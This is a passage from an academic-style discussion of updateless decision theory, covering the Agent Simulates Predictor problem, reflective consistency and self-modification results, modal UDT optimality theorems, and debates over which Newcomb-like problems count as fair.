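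MacAskill and Schwarz both regard this kind of advice as plainly wrong. Nothing the person does now can remove the bomb, and no later predictor will reward the sacrifice. Defenders reply that one should judge a policy over all the cases it covers, and that an agent with the left-box policy almost never sees a bomb. Another reply is that people should commit in advance to taking the left box, even if doing so will be irrational when the time comes. This makes the choice easier to understand, but it no longer supports the claim that someone who sees the bomb is rational to take the left box and burn to death.

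The case is an objection to being updateless, and it does little to decide between dependence relations. Provided that the prediction depends on their policy, updateless agents that use the evidential, causal or functional relation all take the left box, just as they all make the same choice in the transparent Newcomb problem.

Someone who takes the right box because the bomb is already there has a similar reason to two-box in ASP after calculating that the box is empty. But a left-boxer burns in only one case out of 10^24, while the UDT agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 every time it meets the ASP predictor. One can therefore reasonably reject the left box and still see the agent's regular loss in ASP as a defect.

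### Approval from an earlier self

Another argument starts from the premise that a good decision theory should not recommend its own replacement. Yudkowsky calls an agent *reflectively inconsistent* if it wishes it used a different decision algorithm. If a CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's problem and can still change the code the predictor will read, it prefers to rewrite itself as a one-boxer. The second premise is that agents using some better dependence relation would have no such wish.

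The argument has to specify which earlier self gives its approval. Greene reviews three answers:

- David Gauthier advised following a plan if it was the best one at some earlier time, but did not fix the time. Before the prediction the best plan is to one-box, and afterwards it is to two-box.
- Edward McClennen required the agent to have actually made a resolution, so an agent that learns of the prediction only when it sees the boxes takes both.
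- Christopher Meacham used the agent's initial beliefs, from before it had any evidence.

Meacham's answer comes closest to UDT, but Greene finds a difficulty if the agent uses a causal relation. Judging from those initial beliefs, the agent doesn't know whether the prediction has already been made. If it assigns probability b to the prediction still being in the future, and the predictor is nearly perfect, one-boxing gains an expected $1,000,000b and costs $1,000. So the agent should one-box only if b is above 0.001. It is hard to say what b should be for an agent with no evidence.

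The earlier self also needs a dependence relation to compare designs. If the predictor copied its code last week, a CDT agent sees no benefit in becoming a one-boxer today, while an evidential agent in the same position may see one. So the earlier self's approval of a design tends to reflect whichever relation it already uses.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, proved results about when updateless agents keep their design. They represent self-modification as an action that changes how the agent will respond to other observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron, or only pretend to. Their main assumption, *policy fairness*, is that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected payoff.

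Under this assumption, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. The two policies have equal expected payoffs, and the agent already considers both.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because the agent chooses everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later self. They therefore prove a similar result for UDT 1.0, which chooses each action separately. The proof makes several further assumptions:

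- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't set off more modifications.
- The agent expects the same payoff from modifying itself as from pretending to do so while already having the new response.
- It is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know which actions the rule will select.
- It expects that choosing each action separately will give the same result as choosing it jointly with the best response to another observation.
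- When it doesn't yet know which action such a joint calculation will select, it still expects that action to be worth at least as much as the best specific one.

The last assumption requires a great deal of logical knowledge. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The agent must also assign probabilities to its own expected values. Demski and colleagues say a realistic theorem would have to handle *computational uncertainty*, their preferred term for logical uncertainty, but they offer only conjectures about how.

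The formulas use conditional expectations, which express the evidential relation, but the result for UDT 1.1 gives no reason to prefer that relation. Suppose an updateless agent in Newcomb's problem assigns probability r to the opaque box being full, whatever its policy is. It values one-boxing at 1,000,000r and two-boxing at 1,000,000r + 1,000. It sees no benefit in rewriting itself as a one-boxer, which it also values at 1,000,000r. This agent satisfies policy fairness and is content with its own design, yet it takes both boxes.

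Policy fairness fails in Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) if the agent understands the predictor. One program might immediately rewrite itself as "return one box", while another reaches the same output only after a calculation too long for the predictor to summarise. Both programs behave identically, but only the first gets a full box. The agent therefore has a reason to modify itself, which the theorem rules out by assumption but UDT 2 acts on.

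Demski and colleagues also show why it is difficult to specify what the earlier self should know. In their version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $10 on heads. On tails it may pay $100, depending on what the agent would have done on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. Suppose ten practice tosses all land heads, so the probability of another head is 11/12. What the agent should do depends on which possibilities Omega considers:

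- If Omega asks only what the agent would do after those ten heads, paying is worth (1/12) × 100 − (11/12) × 10, a loss of about $0.83. The agent should refuse.
- If Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen, then being willing to pay after ten heads also increases the reward in other cases. It is worth ½ × 100 − (11/12) × 10, or about $40.83, for each time ten heads come up. The agent should pay.

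An updateless agent should thus use the practice tosses to the extent that Omega uses them in its reasoning. Demski and colleagues would like agents to treat facts they compute in the same way. When deciding how many boxes to take, such an agent might use a digit of pi it had computed, but not a prediction. They have not managed to define this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking.

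### What the optimality theorems cover

An optimality theorem seems more objective than the approval of an earlier self. The argument is that if proof-based UDT gets the best possible outcome on every problem in some suitable class, then provable implication is the right relation for those problems.

Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran found such a result in 2014, and Fallenstein gave a version in the logic of provability. It covers problems for which PA proves that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. Each problem of this kind has a fixed list of payoffs, one per action, though the list may be hard to work out. The theorem states that for each such problem one can add some true axioms to PA so that UDT does as well as any agent could. The proof is short:

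1. Add an axiom stating the true payoff for each action.
2. With this axiom, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best payoff.
3. If the agent proved that some action led to an even higher payoff, it would take that action. The axioms are true, so it would receive the higher payoff.
4. But no agent can do better than the best payoff on the list, so the agent never finds such a proof. It takes an action that gives the best payoff.

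Instead of adding the answer as an axiom, which may look like cheating, it is enough to add a sufficiently strong statement of consistency. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* describes this less specific choice, due to Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff. One such statement is that PA doesn't prove that PA proves a contradiction, and harder problems need more layers of "PA proves".

No single agent is optimal on all these problems. For any decision theory, one can construct what Fallenstein calls an "evil" problem, which includes a calculation of what that theory would do when facing it. An agent gets 5 for taking the same action as the theory and 10 for taking the other action. If the theory takes action 1, this is a five-and-ten problem in which the theory gets 5 and a program that always takes action 2 gets 10. The problem is fair by the theorem's definition because it treats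 all agents that take the same action alike.

A version of UDT with stronger axioms can solve the evil problem for a weaker version, but it has an evil problem of its own. One commenter argued that this isn't a serious failure, because the winning agent just knows the answer to a calculation that the losing agent couldn't finish, and the losing agent would win too if someone told it the answer. That defence seems fair when more knowledge helps, but it doesn't work for ASP, where the agent loses after learning the prediction.

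ASP is also outside the theorem's class, because two programs that both take one box may get different amounts. A later result, which Herreshoff helped to work out, shows how quickly optimality fails once a problem responds to proofs. In one problem, an agent wins if PA proves that it takes action a. In another, it wins if PA proves that it takes action b. A program that always takes a wins the one, and a program that always takes b wins the other. But no agent that learns about its problem only through what PA proves can win both:

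1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would get the same answers in both problems and act identically.
2. PA can verify this. So if PA proved that the agent takes a in one problem and b in the other, it would also prove its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, PA can't do that unless it is inconsistent.

Making the agent's proof system stronger doesn't remove the difficulty. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers agents that use increasingly strong systems as their search continues. When another strong system predicts such an agent, a program that always takes the same action can still do better than the agent. The optimality theorem thus supports provable implication where payoffs depend only on actions, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do when payoffs also depend on what someone can prove about it.

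### The right verdict for the right reason

Hebbar argues for logical causality without appealing to payoffs. He holds that a decision theory should express the reasons that, on reflection, make a decision correct, so a theory that reaches the right verdict in some other way is unsatisfactory. He also holds that a graph of logical causes may capture those reasons better than the alternatives do.

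In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent can commit itself in advance to cooperating with its twin. Hebbar doesn't think this commitment is the real reason to cooperate, because if it were, an agent that forgot to commit would have good reason to defect. One could make the same objection to Schwarz's agent that cooperates because it cares about its twin, or to an agent that takes the $10 because of a spurious proof. Each of these agents does the right thing for a reason that would not carry over to similar cases.

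Reasons of this kind are harder to identify in ASP. One could argue that the agent should one-box because the predictor reached its answer by reasoning about the agent, or that it should two-box because it has calculated what is in the box and its choice played no part in that calculation. These reasons correspond to opposite directions of the arrow between the agent's function and the prediction, so requiring the right reason doesn't determine which way the arrow should point.

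The argument may also count against logical causality. Hebbar acknowledges that his construction may be less appealing because its agent pays in logical counterfactual mugging only if it has a separate rule about commitments. He is unsure whether his own intuitions are evidential or based on logical causality, so even he doesn't fully accept the further premise.

This standard is still useful for judging the remedies for ASP. An agent that selects its policy early will one-box because it has not yet worked out the prediction. If the real reason to one-box is that the predictor responds to the agent's policy, one might want the agent to keep acting on that reason after it learns the prediction. Policy selection instead keeps the action the same by binding the agent to an earlier decision, which resembles the commitments that Hebbar finds unsatisfactory.

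### Is the problem fair?

The payoff argument covers only fair problems, so its bearing on ASP depends on what fairness means. Yudkowsky limits the argument to *decision-determined* problems, in which the payoff depends on no fact about the agent except what it chooses, or would choose, in decisions it faces at some point. Newcomb's problem qualifies, because both the prediction and the final payment depend only on the type of choice the agent makes. Yudkowsky notes that Nozick's original version doesn't qualify, because its predictor leaves the box empty for people it expects to decide by tossing a coin, so the payoff also depends on the method of choosing.

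An updateless theory needs a wider class of problems, which Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes as those in which payoffs depend on what the agent would do given any input, including inputs it never receives.

Schwarz doubts that such a definition of fairness can be neutral, because the word "depends" can mean different things. If it means evidential dependence, evidential agents often earn the most. If it means causal dependence, a CDT agent can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff depends partly on box contents that the agent can't affect. The definition may therefore include the dependence relation that the payoff argument was supposed to support.

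Yudkowsky's example of an unfair problem is the Alphabetical Box. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in box A if and only if it expects the agent to choose that box because it comes first in the alphabet. An agent that takes box A for that reason gets the million, while a second agent that takes it hoping to find the million gets nothing. Both make the same choice, so Yudkowsky doesn't regard the second agent's loss as a sign of irrationality.

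ASP has the same feature. Suppose the predictor fills the box only when it finds a short proof of one-boxing:

| What the program does | Perfect predictor | ASP predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, with a short proof | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One-boxes, with no short proof | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two one-boxing programs make the same choice but get different amounts, so ASP is not decision-determined. Chris Leong reached a similar conclusion in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, because the predictor can understand only algorithms below a certain complexity. Another participant in that discussion had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT and found that ASP fitted none of them. That participant had no satisfactory class for ordinary programs without oracles.

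There is still a good case that ASP is more reasonable than the Alphabetical Box. The ASP predictor tries to work out what the agent will do, without rewarding any particular style of thinking, and fails only when the reasoning is too long. A program can get the million by following a simple rule, by caring about the predictor, or by calculating early on that one-boxing is the best policy. In the Alphabetical Box, an agent that chooses by expected payoff gets nothing unless it stops choosing that way. Yudkowsky points out that a self-modifying agent could rewrite itself to choose alphabetically, much as a UDT 2 agent rewrites itself as a one-boxer. But the agent in ASP can keep choosing by expected payoff, as long as it does so in a way the predictor can follow.

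Some participants in Leong's discussion thought ASP could also be fair in a more formal sense. One imagined a long series of ASP problems in which the agent and the predictor can both examine all the earlier rounds. If the predictor is a logical inductor, it will eventually learn how the agent behaves, whatever the agent's source code, so the payoff will depend on the agent's policy rather than its code. This is a good reason to call the series fair, but in a single ASP problem the predictor has no earlier rounds to learn from.

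Another participant considered a problem fair if it captured some aspect of a real one, and thought ASP did so because it resembled the demand game, in which the weaker player gets $9. Leong replied that real life can be unfair too. Other people may have reason to act against anyone who becomes too good at predicting them, but that doesn't show the better predictor has reasoned badly.

It is also unclear whether ASP meets Greene's conditions for a proper test. The payoff must not refer to the agent's decision theory, and ASP seems to meet this condition, since the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing whatever theory the agent uses. But Greene also assumes that the predictor is reliable and that agents have unlimited processing power. In ASP, the predictor is reliable only about programs it can follow, and an agent with unlimited power can always run the predictor. If one instead tests theories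 under limits on time and ability, as Greene allows for non-ideal agents, the test also measures an agent's decision about how long to think.

It may be a mistake to rely so heavily on a definition. One participant asked why anyone would define a class of problems that excludes ASP if some decision theory can handle ASP without doing worse elsewhere. They suggested looking for the theory with the best trade-offs on the problems agents will face. They also argued that a theory could do well on both ASP and other problems by first identifying the type of problem and then using a method that suits it. That could work if identifying the problem took little time, but in ASP a long enough analysis would already reveal the prediction.

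If we judge decision theories by the problems agents will actually face, we don't need to decide whether ASP is fair, but we do need to estimate how common predictors like the one in ASP are. This standard also compares what whole programs earn, as in the first row of the earlier ASP table. A designer deciding what to build has good reason to use that comparison, but an agent that already exists and knows what is in the box would still need a reason to treat its choice as the designer's.
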